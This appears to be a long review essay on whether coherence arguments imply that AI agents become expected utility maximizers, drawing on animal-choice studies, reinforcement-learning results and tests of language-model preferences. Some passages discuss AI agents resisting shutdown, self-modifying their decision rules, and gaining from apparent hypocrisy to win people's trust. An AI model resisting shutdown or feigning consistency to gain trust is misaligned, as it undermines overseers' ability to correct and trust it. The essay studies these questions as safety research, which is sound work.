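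Incomplete preferences seem to make an agent exploitable. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either. It starts with A. A trader offers it B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. Neither swap gives the agent something it likes less than what it has, so it may accept both and end up with the egg but without the dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer B to A−.

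Thornley points out that the agent's preferences allow this loss but do not force it. The agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse A− and keep B. Since it never preferred A− to B, refusing A− does not go against its preferences.

The rule can work in general without ever overriding a preference only if the agent knows what offers are coming, reasons backward from the last one and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would override a preference only if the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that reasoned backward would not have turned down A to reach a choice between two worse options.

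The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that starts with the album may trade it for the egg, but one that has just given up the egg and a dollar to get the album will refuse the same trade. An observer who recorded only the two items would think the agent inconsistent, as with the forager that checked a poor patch on every tenth visit. In both cases, the inconsistency arises because the policy depends on more than the current pair of options.

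Some critics reply that the agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete. After it has swapped A for B and refused A−, its choices fit a ranking with B at least equal to A and A above A−. But if the trader had made different offers, the agent's choices might have fit a different ranking. No single ranking describes what it would do in every case, so an observer would have to know the agent's history to predict its choices.

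Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is powerful and incoherent but does not follow dominated strategies. Thornley answered that any powerful agent with a gap like the one between the egg and the album would qualify. This shows that such agents are possible, but not that developers are likely to build them. Thornley grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can might well get something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly disputes the claim that an agent built some other way will later turn itself into an expected utility maximizer to avoid exploitation.

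This matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent has no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, it has no reason to spend resources changing the timing. A small improvement to one outcome would give an indifferent agent such a reason, but not an agent whose preferences between the two are incomplete.

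### The dispute over "strong coherence"

While Shah and Thornley ask what follows from the theorems, other sceptics start with the minds that already exist. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defines a strongly coherent system as one with permanent final goals, whose decisions roughly maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Not every behaviour meets this definition. The twitching robot's, for example, maximizes a utility function over whole histories rather than states of the world.

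The post argues that people and other animals are not strongly coherent and that deep learning, the method behind current AI models, is unlikely to produce systems that are. It draws on shard theory, which treats values as influences on decisions that are active only in some situations. Rewards strengthen these influences, and an agent can come to value for its own sake something that was originally only useful. Mammals seem to value play and friendship in this way, although these evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. The author would refuse a pill that turned people into expected utility maximizers, and calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

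An animal whose values change with the situation may still have a fixed utility function. The bird at dusk preferred the safe option on some evenings and the risky one on others, but it always maximized its chance of survival. The starlings are a better example for shard theory, because even when full they preferred a key they had first used when hungry.

One commenter on the post expects agents to resolve conflicts among the things they care about most without becoming utility maximizers in every respect, since that would require them to change in ways they do not want. On this view, some of the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes remains, but it does not lead all the way to strong coherence. Another commenter expects a superintelligent agent to examine its jumble of influences and turn them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. Animals cannot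 rewrite themselves in this way, so they may be poor evidence about what such an agent would do.

Third, an agent with changeable values might build a strongly coherent successor without changing itself. People are already trying to build powerful AI agents without first making themselves coherent. The post replies that nobody knows how to design such a successor directly, and that training has not produced one.

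Some defenders of the coherence argument also reply that humans are more coherent than mice, so greater intelligence seems to bring greater coherence. Experiments on choice do not clearly support this. Mice chose consistently among water rewards that differed in one respect, while people often show decoy effects when options differ in several. Those tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but they show that the claim must be about something other than consistent choice. A person can save for years to buy a house and change plans when prices rise, and nobody has seen a mouse do anything similar. This is evidence that people pursue distant goals better than mice do, but not that their choices between pairs of options fit a single ranking better.

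### What adaptive inconsistency changes

The 2014 post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* introduced the foraging model of McNamara and colleagues to LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate about coherence. According to the post, the result should not surprise careful readers, because an animal may prefer A to B when more B is likely to be available later without preferring A to B in all circumstances.

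One reader asked whether the result was trivial, since animals that violate the axioms must be following strategies that violate them. The author replied that these strategies seem irrational but turn out to be rational on closer examination. Gintis offered the same redescription. It leaves the three numbered statements of the coherence argument intact, but it undermines two further conclusions that people may be tempted to draw from them.

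Part of the argument is that strong optimization will make an agent's individual choices fit a stable ranking of the items on offer. But the forager that chose S over M, M over L and L over S was already doing as well as possible. Following each fixed ranking in the table would reverse one of its three choices.

| Fixed ranking, best to worst | Choice that changes | Rate of gain with best policy | Rate of gain with fixed ranking |
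|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, L | S over L | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| M, L, S | M over S | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| L, S, M | L over M | 2.00 | 1.95 |

The other three possible rankings reverse two choices each. A forager that follows any fixed ranking therefore gathers less food in at least one environment. If developers trained an artificial forager in all three environments and rewarded it for its rate of gain, good training would produce the cycle.

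All three of Grace's routes could then favour the apparent inconsistency. An agent would lose food if it noticed the cycle and "repaired" it, or if its makers penalized cycles without checking what caused them. A rival with a fixed ranking would gather food more slowly. This does not contradict Grace, for whom coherence depends on internal preferences, because the forager wants a high rate of gain and has no internal conflict to resolve.

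An agent that makes inconsistent choices is not necessarily exploitable. A money pump needs the agent to hold all the conflicting preferences at once, or to switch between them when the trader wants. The forager does neither unless a trader misleads it about how long M will stay.

Some adaptive rules are exploitable. The chooser that used selective integration, for example, lost 1.5 units each time it went around its cycle of three foods. But if the same rule gained it 0.01 units on every ordinary choice by protecting it from noise, it would still gain overall as long as it went around the cycle less than once in 150 choices. "Liable to follow dominated strategies" can mean that an agent would lose in some imaginable situation, which is what the money pump establishes. It can also mean that the agent will often lose in the situations it meets, which is what selection and training mainly act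 on. If clever traders became common, the same rule would become a handicap, so coherent rivals could change which rules succeed.

The animal models are consistent with the claim that an optimal policy maximizes something, because theorists build them by choosing a quantity and working out which policy maximizes it. The forager maximizes its rate of gain, the predator maximizes its chance of survival, and the lineage in the valley maximizes its long-run growth. An AI agent could likewise pursue a single goal very effectively while making choices that look inconsistent when examined individually.

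These models also show how to avoid Shah's objection that calling an agent coherent can be an empty claim. The twitching robot's utility function is constructed from its behaviour, so no behaviour could prove it wrong. With the forager, a researcher specifies the goal first and then predicts when the forager's preferences will switch. If they don't switch then, the forager is either making a mistake or pursuing some other goal. To call an AI agent coherent in this stronger sense, a researcher would have to specify what it is trying to achieve and predict when its preferences will change.

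Some inconsistencies are by-products of other useful traits. If Cohen and colleagues are right that their roundworms' reversals are a "bug", natural selection has left a real inconsistency in place, perhaps because the worm has so few neurons to spare. That supports Grace's caution about how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It does not show that the pressure is absent, since an agent that could easily remove the same bug would have less reason to keep it.

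## Which causes of inconsistency would survive the training of an AI agent

Developers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a program or a person scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. If an inconsistent pattern of choice raises the score, training should preserve it. The table lists the causes of inconsistency found in animals and whether each would likely survive training. Most of these answers are based on reasoning, although researchers have tested parts of them on small artificial agents.

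| Cause in animals | Counterpart for an AI agent | Does standard training reward the response? | Would more computing power remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reserves | Remaining budget, time before a deadline | Yes, if these vary in training | No |
| Options that come and go | Queued tasks, tools that may become unavailable | Yes, if these vary in training | No |
| Uncertain conditions | Not knowing what kind of task it faces | Yes | Not by itself |
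| Risk shared by a lineage | Many copies of one model making the same choice | No | The response would not arise |
| Noise and costly computation | Approximate calculation, limited time to reason | Yes | Mostly, on easy problems |

### Budgets, deadlines and queues

An agent that is rewarded only for finishing before a deadline is in much the same position as the bird at dusk. Suppose it can repair a program either by a method that always takes 20 minutes or by one that takes 5 minutes or an hour, with equal odds. With 30 minutes left, it should use the reliable method, but with 10 minutes left it should gamble, because the reliable method can no longer finish in time.

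A queue of tasks affects an agent's choices in the same way that the food a forager expects to find next affects the forager's. Suppose users value a thorough report at 10 points and a quick one at 7, and the agent needs 5 minutes for the first and 2 for the second. If nothing else is waiting, it should write the thorough report. If many requests are waiting, it should write quick reports, because they earn 3.5 points a minute and thorough ones earn only 2. An observer who didn't know about the queue would see the agent's preference reverse for no apparent reason.

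Faster hardware would not prevent this. At double the speed, quick reports earn 7 points a minute and thorough ones 4, so the agent should still switch to quick reports when the queue fills up. The developer could clear the queue by running a separate copy of the agent for each request, but every copy costs money. At the original speed, a thorough report earns 3 more points for 3 more minutes of work, so the quick one is better whenever a minute of computing costs more than 1 point is worth. Cheaper computing changes when the agent should switch, but its choices still depend on its budget.

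The analysis so far describes the best policy, but training may not find it. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models as long-running agents, analyses a minimal example with two actions and two contexts. In the first context, action 1 gives a reward of 0.6 and action 2 gives 0.4. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The table compares an agent that always takes action 1 with one that responds to the context.

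| How often the first context occurs | Average reward from always taking action 1 | Average reward from responding to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.60 |

If the first context makes up 90 percent of training, the fixed habit loses only 0.02, so the agent gains little from responding to the context. *Connect the Dots* proves that a basic form of reinforcement learning produces a policy that responds to the context if the two contexts are balanced enough in training. Otherwise, the agent becomes biased towards one action and does badly when conditions change, as in the last row.

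The agent with the fixed habit is more consistent in a narrow sense, because its choices always fit a single ranking of the two actions. But an agent whose preferences never change with its deadline or queue may just have had too little variety in training.

Reversals caused by real deadlines and queues do not harm the agent unless someone deceives it, for example by falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire.

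### Learning which task it faces

Developers can train an agent with memory on many related tasks, so that it learns to work out which task it is facing. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues did this with small neural networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Each 20-step episode began with a new task drawn at random from a fixed range. In ten sets of tasks, the network predicted what it would observe next, and in four it chose between two levers with unknown payoffs.

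After training, the networks' predictions and earnings were almost identical to those of a Bayes-optimal agent, which knows how common each task is and updates its beliefs perfectly. Networks given only the last few steps as input did far worse.

An agent that is optimal for one range of tasks can look biased outside it. In one of the lever games, the first lever paid out on an average of two thirds of pulls across all episodes, and the second on one third. After n pulls of each lever, s of them successful, a Bayes-optimal agent estimates the chance of a payout as

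(2 + s) / (3 + n) for the first lever, and (1 + s) / (3 + n) for the second

If each lever has given a reward on 3 of 6 pulls, the agent estimates their chances of reward at 56 and 44 percent, so it prefers the first lever even though their records are identical. This preference is correct in the training range, but in a new setting where the levers are equally good, it is as groundless as the starlings' preference for the key they had used when hungry.

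The bias shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. After 30 payouts in 60 pulls of each lever, its estimates are 51 and 49 percent. But if the agent's memory is wiped before every episode, the bias returns each time. Mikulik and colleagues tested their networks on slightly longer episodes but not on tasks outside the training range, so they did not measure the bias that the formula predicts.

Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, measured a bias of this kind in simulated creatures that evolved. Each creature had a neural network with four or eight hidden units and, throughout its life, guessed the next digit of a repeating string of zeros and ones. Two thirds of the digits were ones, and the strings were 3 to 729 digits long. The creatures that guessed best were more likely to reproduce. After 1,000 generations,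 the researchers tested the final population on the same digits in random order.

| Creatures | Accuracy on the repeating string | Accuracy on the random sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Those able to learn their string | Nearly 100% | About 56% |
| Those whose string was too long for their network | About 67% | About 67% |

The creatures that could not learn their string always guessed 1, which is also the best policy for a random sequence. Those that had learned their string guessed 1 only about two thirds of the time, which is probability matching. The more capable creatures therefore did worse on the random test, so greater capability does not always reduce bias.

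The bias may still improve accuracy on balance. Feher da Silva and Baldo point out that learning a pattern raises accuracy by a third, while matching on a random sequence lowers it by only a ninth. Pattern learners therefore do better overall if more than a quarter of the sequences they meet contain a pattern they can learn.

None of these creatures evolved with both random and learnable sequences, and Feher da Silva and Baldo doubt that any network trained only on learnable patterns would recognize randomness. The developers of an AI agent could include random sequences in its training. Mikulik and colleagues did, and their networks learned to give almost exactly the right odds. Wider training should therefore remove this bias, but others can remain in situations outside the training range. More computing power alone does not help, because an agent cannot work out conditions for which it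 has no evidence from training or experience. Someone may be able to exploit the agent by presenting it with a new situation that resembles a familiar one.

### Rewards based on comparison

The rats that slowed down when their reward got worse were reacting to the difference between what they received and what they expected. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether such comparisons help artificial agents learn. Their agents searched a grid of squares for food, which was worth 1 point for each step they spent on it. The researchers judged the agents by their points, but trained them on a different reward:

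w₁ · r + w₂ · (r − Q) + w₃ · (r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points the agent has just received, Q is its current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The three weights set how much the agent learns from the points themselves, from comparing them with its expectations, and from comparing them with its aspiration level. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led to the most points.

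| What the agent learned from | Average points when food stayed in place | Average points when food moved every 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Aspiration only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and aspiration | 2,067 | 2,846 |

With an aspiration level of 0.95, every step on an empty square gives a reward of −0.95. The agent soon values that square below the ones it hasn't tried, so it moves on. An agent that learns only from points gets zero from every empty square and wanders more or less at random until it finds the food.

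Aspiration also helps when the food moves. The agents treat a reward one step later as worth 99 percent as much, so 1 point per step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An aspiration level of 0.95 reduces the reward at the food to 0.05 per step, which is worth 5. When the food disappears, an agent can unlearn a value of 5 quickly, but an agent that has learned a value of 100 keeps returning to the empty square for a long time.

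A fixed aspiration level changes how the agent learns but not which policy is best. Over a lifetime of fixed length, subtracting 0.95 from the reward at every step lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An agent that explores better should therefore have less need to compare rewards with an aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues used very simple learners that explored mostly by taking occasional random actions and built no model of their surroundings, so the gains they found may not carry over to large modern agents.

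Comparison could also do harm. On a larger grid, finding the food sent the agent back to the start. One agent that learned only from comparison with its aspiration level valued the starting squares so negatively that it avoided the food. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach it. Adding the comparison with expectations prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life.

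### Many copies, one risk

A developer may run a million copies of one model, all of which could make the same mistake on the same day. AI agents therefore face shared risk at least as much as Brennan and Lo's nesting animals do, but standard training does not teach them to hedge. Reinforcement learning would favour always nesting in the valley, the policy that ended in extinction, because it maximizes average reward across separate attempts. Population growth instead compounds from one generation to the next.

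An AI agent would benefit from hedging if its objective also involved multiplication. Suppose an agent reinvests everything it earns, and the developers reward the logarithm of its final wealth. If the odds and payoffs match those of the nesting example, it should put 75 percent of its money on sun and 25 percent on rain in every round. Unlike an animal, which cannot divide its nest, the agent can divide its money between the two bets, so it does not need to choose at random. Competition could also favor hedging if developers kept only the agents that still had money after many rounds.

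Better information reduces the need to hedge, and an animal that could foresee the weather perfectly would not need to hedge at all. Suppose that forecasts are right 95 percent of the time in both sun and rain. The best lineage would still hedge a little, putting 98 percent of its nests in the valley when the forecast is for sun and 86 percent on the plateau when the forecast is for rain.

Developers can also make an agent cautious by changing its training experience. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) altered the training environment so that it tended to produce the outcomes the agent valued least. In a simplified version, they multiplied the probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the value the agent places on that outcome, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A negative β makes bad outcomes more likely.

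Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 10 with equal odds and β is −0.1. In training, the 10 comes up only 27 percent of the time, so the gamble averages 2.7. An agent that maximizes its average reward in training learns to prefer a guaranteed 3. If it keeps that preference in ordinary conditions, where the gamble averages 5, it will look risk-averse. In experiments, the altered training made agents sensitive to risk. A positive β favours risk-seeking agents.

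The same researchers also trained agents to respond to unfamiliar situations. They first trained a group of agents on one set of tasks. These agents agreed about those tasks but disagreed about new ones, and another agent learned how to act when the group disagreed. That agent became cautious about unfamiliar situations if they had led to low payoffs in its training.

This kind of caution can violate expected utility theory, as Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments illustrate. Suppose one bag holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds 100 red and black marbles in an unknown mix. Someone may prefer to bet on the first bag whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the second bag fits both choices, because red and black would each need a chance below a half.

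A trader could exploit an agent with this preference if the agent considers offers one at a time. Suppose the agent holds two tickets on the unknown bag, one that pays $1 for red and one that pays $1 for black. If it values each at 40 cents, the trader can buy both for 80 cents, although together they are certain to pay $1. An agent that considered the two tickets together would refuse.

### When computation is noisy or expensive

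Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, trained an agent to choose among three gambles. Before choosing, the agent could calculate a gamble's expected value or compare two prizes or two probabilities. Each calculation or comparison slightly reduced its score, and noise could make the result wrong. The agent earned 1 point for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and lost 1 for any other choice.

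Nobody programmed the agent to use decoys, but after 3 million training samples it favoured the gamble that beat the decoy, as people do. It usually began by calculating all three values, and when the two best gambles were nearly equal, it also compared their prizes. Using comparisons as well as calculations led to better choices, as in the model by Howes and colleagues.

| Change to the task | Effect of the decoy on the agent's choices |
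|---|---|
| More error in calculations | Stronger |
| More error in comparisons | Weaker |
| Higher charge for each calculation or comparison | Weaker |

This experiment shows that training for reward can produce a decoy effect, but the researchers added the noise themselves. An AI agent with a calculator can multiply a probability by a prize exactly, so the decoy gives it no useful information. The last row also shows that lowering the penalty for computation does not always make choices more consistent. If an agent's calculations stay noisy, a lower penalty lets it make more comparisons, and the decoy effect grows.

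Some problems are too hard to calculate exactly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, on pairs of equivalent positions, such as mirror images. The program usually scored both positions similarly, but in a small share of pairs the scores differed widely. Redescribing the positions cannot remove this inconsistency, because they do not differ in any way that matters to the game.

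More search made the program more consistent, but slowly. Each tenfold increase in search reduced the number of inconsistencies by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 2, a hundredfold reduction would require more than 4 million times as much search.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar test of six general-purpose language models. Scores differed by more than three pawns in 13.0 percent of the pairs for the most consistent model and 40.9 percent for the least consistent.

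Faster computers make little difference to problems where the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 60 yes-or-no decisions to make, each affecting the value of the others, has about a billion billion combinations to consider. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 37 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 10 more decisions in the same time. Better methods solve many such problems without checking every combination, but computer scientists believe that some are hard for any method.

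*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) adds limits on computing power to decision theory. If an agent's choices are feasible to compute and satisfy the expected utility axioms, they amount to a form of choice bracketing, or making related decisions separately. Camara shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that look irrational to an observer.

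Suppose a printer costs 3 and ink costs 1, and together they are worth 10 but neither is worth anything alone. An agent that judges each purchase separately buys neither and misses a gain of 6. With thousands of products on sale, it could consider a few promising combinations and might find this one. But if the other products on sale affect which combinations it considers, adding a product that it doesn't buy could change its choice among the others. Forcing the agent to be consistent could then leave it worse off.

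### How training differs from natural selection

Natural selection responds to an animal's lifetime success, so it barely affects a choice that makes little difference to survival or reproduction. Developers, by contrast, can penalize an AI agent for a single inconsistent answer, even if it does little harm. This feedback pushes agents towards coherence if the people or programs that give it are consistent, but human raters have biases too.

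Many developers ask people which of two answers is better and use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the scores and β measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. If the scores differ by 1, a rater chooses the better answer 88 percent of the time when β is 2, but only 62 percent of the time when β is 0.5. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically use the same β for every comparison, although people are less reliable where a bias is at work. They had a language model judge how likely a cognitive bias was in each comparison and adjusted β accordingly. The final model was more rational, even when the raters' preferences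 were strongly biased.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A as answers to one question. It can still reward a decoy effect. "Buy brand 1" when two brands are on offer and "buy brand 2" when a decoy is added are answers to different questions, so both can score highly. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which included a decoy test, reported that language models trained to follow instructions showed cognitive biases.

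Adversarial testing also pushes agents towards coherence. Developers can build an adversary to find an agent's weaknesses, whereas an animal may never meet a trader who can find its own. In the study of Leela Chess Zero, researchers found more failures when they replaced random sampling with an algorithm that evolved positions to make the program as inconsistent as possible. Developers could train an agent on such failures, which would most strongly discourage the inconsistencies easiest to exploit. But if they also penalized reversals caused by a real change in the agent's budget or deadline, they would make it worse at its job.

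Computers can easily repeat a task, which helps to remove noise. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 attempts will be right 92 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer does not remove a bias that affects every attempt. Practice also seems to make people more consistent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that fewer people violated transitivity and several other rules in the last round of an experiment than in the first. The improvement was less clear for Independence, which 32 percent violated in the first round and 25 percent in the last (p = 0.060).

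Rewarding only the best of several attempts can also teach an agent to gamble. Suppose developers let an agent try each task ten times and reward only its best result. A safe method always scores 5, and a risky one scores 0 or 10 with equal odds. The best of ten risky attempts will almost certainly score 10, so training favours the risky method. If a user later gives the agent only one attempt, and it hasn't learned to take the number of attempts into account, it will score 0 half the time and average no more than it would with the safe method.

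The effect of self-modification is the most speculative. Grace notes that the pressure to become coherent depends on how hard it is to reform, which could be much easier for an AI agent that can change its own decision rules than for an animal. Such an agent would have reason to remove inconsistencies like the conflicting chess scores whenever avoiding the mistakes they cause was worth the effort of repair, but no reason to remove reversals that help it meet deadlines.

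Grace adds that even a coherent agent may face pressure to change if its values differ from its user's. Suppose a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but the user's agent pays $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Together, the user and the agent could have done better, so the user has a reason to change the agent. Grace also suggests that evolution may have favoured some apparent incoherence because hypocrisy can benefit social animals. An AI agent that has to win the trust of people or other agents might benefit similarly, and self-modification could then preserve or even increase the inconsistency.

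## What tests of language models show about their consistency

Researchers have begun to measure consistency in language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. They use "coherence" to mean either that a model's stated preferences fit a single utility function or that its repeated attempts at the same task agree.

A model can make repeatable choices without having transitive preferences, or the reverse. Suppose it always chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a fig, and a fig over an apple. It makes the same choices on every attempt, but its preferences form a cycle. Another model might choose an apple over a pear 70 percent of the time, a pear over a fig 70 percent, and an apple over a fig 80 percent. Its choices often differ between attempts, but its majority choices fit one ranking.

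### Fitting a utility function to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they labeled two outcomes A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only a one-letter answer. They presented every pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

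They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the values that best fit the answers. The fitted chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

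Under this formula, the outcome with the higher average is always more likely to be chosen, so the formula cannot reproduce cycles and will predict poorly if a model's choices contain many. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

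Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory. The utility of a gamble with even odds of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes, and the discrepancy shrank as models grew. It also shrank for events with unstated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be a weighted average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning. A ranking alone does not determine the distances between utilities, so these tests assume that how often a model chooses an option measures how strongly the model prefers it. But a model might choose one option over another 99 percent of the time just because the comparison is easy.

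The fitted utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. A model might deny some of these preferences if asked about them directly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

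When a preference was weak, the order of the options could decide the answer. Between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing the first option as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders counts this pattern as a 50–50 preference, and the fitted utilities then predicted the remaining choices better.

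If this redescription is right, position will matter only when two options are close in value. But a simple bias towards the first option would have the same effect, because it would decide close comparisons but be outweighed by strong preferences. The two explanations differ in how much a trader could gain. Suppose GPT-4o still chose whatever came first when the sum was $2,900 or $3,100. A trader could sell it the car for $3,100 by listing the car first, then buy the car back for $2,900 by listing the money first, making $200. An agent that valued the car at one exact sum would refuse at least one of these trades.

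### Making one option better step by step

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still predict new ones poorly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the same list and rewrote each at seven levels, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. In the example given in the instructions for writing these "ladders", a poor-quality generator becomes an excellent one. A separate model checked that each step was an improvement, and the researchers kept 100 of 146 ladders.

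The test compared every level of each ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with each option shown first in half the trials. If a model values the improvement, its chance of choosing the ladder outcome over a given statement should never fall as the outcome gets better. Plotting that chance across the seven levels gave 3,000 curves per model, and a single dip, even from 50 to 48 percent, made a curve fail.

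The share of curves that passed averaged 59.5 percent, and ranged from 10.1 percent for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two levels of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. This makes the dips hard to explain by redescribing the outcomes. If a model had treated a supposedly better outcome as having a hidden drawback, it should also have rejected that outcome in the direct comparison.

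The test is very strict, however. A curve has six steps, so a pass rate of 59.5 percent is what we would expect if each step had an independent 8 percent chance of going the wrong way. A dip in the curve also doesn't necessarily make the model's preferences cyclic. A model might choose an outcome over some statement 90 percent of the time, but choose an improved version of that outcome over the same statement only 80 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, the standard that the grey jays failed, but the model still prefers both versions to the statement, and a money pump requires the majority preference to reverse.

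The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (working through the question in text before answering).

| Model | Curves that never dip, without reasoning | Curves that never dip, with reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
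| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of dips in five of the six models, by a wide margin in the GPT-5.4 family. Size mattered less, and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small models more coherent.

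The last two columns suggest that the improvement may also have come from more curves becoming flat. A curve that stays at 0 or 100 percent from the worst level to the best never dips, so it passes. In every model, fewer curves showed a significant trend with reasoning, as one would expect if more of them were flat. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, also had notably flat curves. It isn't inconsistent for a model to always choose saving a life over a pay rise of any size, but those choices don't test whether it values larger pay rises more. A fairer score would count only the curves that change.

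The results also varied by topic. Models without reasoning passed the test on 68 percent of curves about life and species but only 38 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, but these averages come from only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Most outcomes on a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids are far apart in value, so a model can make many small errors without producing a cycle. Ladders consist of outcomes close in value, where small errors show up. Large models therefore seem to have a rough ranking that is reliable only when outcomes differ greatly in value.

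### Whether preferences work as incentives

A model's preference ranking matters more for safety if it affects what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889.

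The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. They compared work done for an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking with work done for one from the bottom third. Three other models judged each of 8,400 pairs without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

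| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Explicit appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it, but the promised outcomes made no detectable difference. Judges also compared work done for a sponsor who would fund something harmful with work done with no sponsor. They preferred the sponsored work only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

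A model may have ignored the promise because it did not believe in the sponsor. It may also have learned to do good work whoever benefits, which is a consistent policy and what most developers want from a translator. The null result therefore does not show that the preferences are incoherent, but it does limit what we can infer about an agent's goals from a fitted utility function. Grace's argument that agents will resolve conflicts among their preferences applies to preferences that drive behaviour, and these did not affect how well the models worked.

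Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects on task performance. A preference may affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it performs a task.

### Rankings of moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

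A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, so they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of repeating the questions. They then tested each set against three standards.

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | The favourite in every pair follows one ranking | 36 of 60 |
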